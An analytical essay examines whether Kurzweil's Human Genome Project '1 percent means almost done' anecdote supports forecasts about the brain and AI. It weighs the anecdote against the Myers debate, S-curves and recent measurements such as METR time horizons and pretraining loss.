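Kurzweil tells the genome story mainly to people who doubt his forecasts about the brain and AI. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, from about 2005, he said that researchers had already simulated the cerebellum and 15 regions of the auditory cortex, and that their work would speed up "just as it did for the genome project".

In 2007, as O'Keefe reported, Kurzweil believed that humanity was near its own "1% moment". The 1 percent was probably a figure of speech, because the dates he gave don't follow from the story's arithmetic. He told an audience that spring that information technologies were doubling in power every year, and seven yearly doublings from 2007 would have ended in 2014. But he expected computers to surpass human intelligence by 2027, and he put the Singularity, when technology advances too fast for unaided humans to comprehend,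 at around 2045. Going from 1 to 100 percent by 2027 takes a doubling every three years, and by 2045 one every five or six years.

Kurzweil used the story most directly in August 2010, in an argument with the biologist PZ Myers. According to press reports, Kurzweil had predicted that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain within about a decade. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design. He estimated that the genome takes up about 800 million bytes, or 50 million after compression, and that about half of the compressed data describes the brain, which comes to a million lines of code. Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the design isn't in the genome. He said the brain takes shape as cells interact during development, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Kurzweil's scheme could store one brain protein, RHEB, in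 about 12 bytes, but understanding what it does requires knowing how it works with several other proteins.

In his open letter, Kurzweil replied that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades, and he told the genome story to defend that forecast. The story answers only part of Myers's case. Myers did forecast slow progress, saying that by 2020 no computer would be able to work out all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. But his main complaint was that Kurzweil had misunderstood the problem, and faster progress would not correct that misunderstanding.

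The story works as an argument about AI only if a single quantity with a known endpoint measures progress, that quantity grows by a constant factor each period, the growth lasts until the endpoint, and reaching the endpoint delivers what people were promised.

### A percentage needs a total

Sequencing the genome had a known endpoint, because scientists in the 1990s already knew the genome's size to within a few percent. General intelligence has no agreed total, so "1 percent" of it has no clear meaning. A test has a top score, but a program can reach it on an algebra exam without mastering the rest of mathematics.

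Kurzweil's own example shows the same problem with understanding the brain. He said in the interview that the cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons, so researchers had simulated more than 50 percent of the brain by about 2005, if progress is counted in neurons. By the logic of the genome story, they were less than one doubling from finishing, but five years later Kurzweil still expected the work to take up to two decades.

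The best defense of Kurzweil is that a mistake about the total makes little difference. If the total is ten times larger than people thought, the project needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, extra doublings, so at one doubling a year it finishes three years and four months late. That delay is small for a forecast made decades ahead, and the exact percentage that critics dispute changes the finish date by only a few years.

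This reply still requires a known total and a steady doubling time. Without a known total, nobody can tell whether the error is tenfold or a billionfold, and a billionfold error adds 30 doublings. If each doubling takes five years, even a tenfold error adds more than sixteen years.

Suppose a team believes its project is 1 percent done, but the true figure is 0.01 percent. If the amount completed doubles every year, the team expects to finish in seven years. By then it has done only 1.28 percent, about what it thought it had done at the start, and it needs more than six further doublings. Watching the growth wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the yearly doubling is the same in either case. The team could discover it only by finding out how much work there was in total.

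### Whether the doubling lasts

The genome total grew unevenly, doubling every six to sixteen months, and the project still finished early. Kurzweil's argument doesn't need perfectly steady growth either, and a change in the growth rate would hurt it only if growth slowed. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

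Critics object that many technologies follow an S-curve, which is almost impossible to tell from an exponential early on. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. At 1 percent of the limit, the quantity is still growing at 99 percent of its original rate. But in the time an exponential takes to go from 1 percent to 99 percent, a logistic curve starting at the same point reaches only 50 percent, and it needs as long again to reach 99.

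Kurzweil's answer is that a new method takes over when the old one reaches its limits. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected engineers to reach the limits of shrinking transistors by 2019 at the latest, and computing to keep growing by other means. Kurzweil (2011) gave an example from AI in *The new era of health + medicine*. People once equated the field with expert systems, which follow rules supplied by human specialists, and wrote articles about everything AI could never do. Other methods then succeeded where expert systems had failed.

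The next method can take a long time to arrive. Expert systems were most fashionable in the 1980s, and according to a Cato Institute review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, neural networks came to the fore in the mid-2010s. Sequencing the last 8 percent of the genome also had to wait nearly two decades for better machines. Both cases fit the claim that a new method eventually arrives, but the accuracy of a forecast with a date also depends on when it arrives.

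Critics also accuse Kurzweil of choosing convenient examples. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet him $20,000 that no computer would match a human by 2029, told O'Keefe that Kurzweil was "very good at having a lot of curves that point up to the right". Other curves flattened long ago, such as the speed of airliners. Airlines have had nothing as fast as Concorde since it stopped flying in 2003. Kurzweil can answer that his law covers information technologies, not aircraft, but he also told O'Keefe that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology", which makes it hard to say what the law excludes.

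The genome story has a selection problem, since people tell it only because the project finished. A project that stalled at 1 percent wouldn't make a good anecdote. To find out how often 1 percent means "almost done", someone would have to collect every project that got that far, including those that stalled.

### What the endpoint delivers

Supporters of the Human Genome Project promised better medicine as well as a genome sequence. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 blog post by the science journalist John Horgan, used the slow medical progress to argue against Kurzweil. Horgan quoted Nicholas Wade of the New York Times, who wrote that ten years after the working draft, geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common diseases. Another Times reporter had found experts who thought the amount of data might have slowed the drug industry. In Horgan's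 view, researchers in genetics and neuroscience kept finding deeper levels of complexity, which had delayed medical uses.

Horgan was judging after only ten years. In 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that acts through a gene whose role researchers had found by comparing many people's DNA. So some of the benefits did come, but well after the sequence was finished.

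Kurzweil largely agrees. In the 2011 essay he wrote that completing the genome was "just the beginning of another even more daunting process", understanding it. He blamed the disappointment on too much attention to single genes, and said that knowledge of biological processes was also growing exponentially. This applies the same argument to biological understanding, which nobody knows how to total.

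AI has a similar gap between scores and usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff found none of them useful. Later models may well do better, but for now a high score on tasks that a computer can check doesn't guarantee good work on tasks that need judgement.

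### What measurements of AI show

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means the time skilled people need, which METR's researchers estimate for a large set of tasks, mostly in software.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America puts it at four months.

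*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although it could still be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reply about wrong totals works well here, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth.

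Linear forecasts of AI have fared badly. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. A straight line from almost nothing in 2019 would add about 45 minutes a year and reach less than six hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast based on the exponential trend instead. The trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too low. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that result isn't strong evidence by itself, but the previous six years of doubling had already ruled out the straight line.

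People who expect fast progress can also overestimate it. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but found that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

Another measure, pretraining loss, tracks how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, which it learns to do in the first stage of being built. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next piece, averaged over all the pieces (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

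*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looked at 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

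Extending the old trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast. That forecast would have been exponential, because a straight line in log-perplexity means that perplexity changes by a constant factor. Assuming a constant factor can therefore mislead a forecaster just as assuming a constant amount can, even if the error this time was in the direction that favors Kurzweil's argument.

It isn't clear why the break happened. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample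 is small.

The flat years support Kurzweil's claim about new methods. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, around when these models appeared. In a separate comparison, it found that three of four measures had sped up. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which comes from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

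Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this later training. That may be why different measures disagree about 2026. Two capability indexes, one of them Epoch's, lack the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. In a note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

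Some direct evidence also supports the feedback between generations of technology that Kurzweil's law relies on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The range is wide and the report covers only one company, but it is far better evidence about AI than the history of the Human Genome Project.

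### Whether any measure has an endpoint

None of these measures has a known point that could count as 100 percent. A time horizon can keep growing indefinitely, so any endpoint has to be chosen. A horizon of 12 hours is 0.6 percent of a 2,000-hour working year and 0.015 percent of a forty-year career of 80,000 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the working year in about two and a half years and the whole career in a little over four.

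Choosing between those two lines changes the date by less than two years, although one is forty times as long as the other. That is a point in Kurzweil's favour, but the calculation assumes that the trend continues to tasks far longer than METR can test well, and that a career is one long task of the kind METR uses. Cotra described the test as nearly saturated even at 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

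Log-perplexity has a lower limit, because no model can predict every word a person will write, but nobody knows where that limit is or what a model that reached it could do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among the problems named in Pachocki's post. Epoch's index has no maximum, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of about 154 in November 2025 can't be converted into a percentage of the way to a final score.

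### The brain forecast in 2026

The forecast Kurzweil defended against Myers runs until about 2030 and hasn't come true yet. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't explain how a brain works.

Some of the obstacles have shrunk. Myers complained in 2010 that biologists couldn't even predict how a protein folds from its sequence, and in 2020 the AI program AlphaFold did this accurately for most proteins in a standard test. Myers also correctly forecast that no program would be able to derive all of a protein's functions by 2020.

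The forecast will be hard to score, because people can disagree about what counts as understanding the brain's "principles of operation". *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 critique by the science writer John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, found similar loopholes in many of Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. He defended one about eyeglasses that project images into the eye by saying that some such systems existed. The Cato Institute review says that his 2024 book describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a simple repeating structure of modules with about 100 neurons each. By the standard he applied to the eyeglasses, he could already count that as success, but on a stricter reading, someone still has to show how such modules produce thought.

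Rennie described Kurzweil's plan as reverse-engineering the brain and using the result to build an AI that could pass as human by 2029. Developers have mostly skipped the first step. Pachocki describes today's AI as the product of training a predictor on a very large amount of data, which doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. Kurzweil's 2029 prediction for AI could therefore come true even if he is wrong about reverse-engineering the brain.
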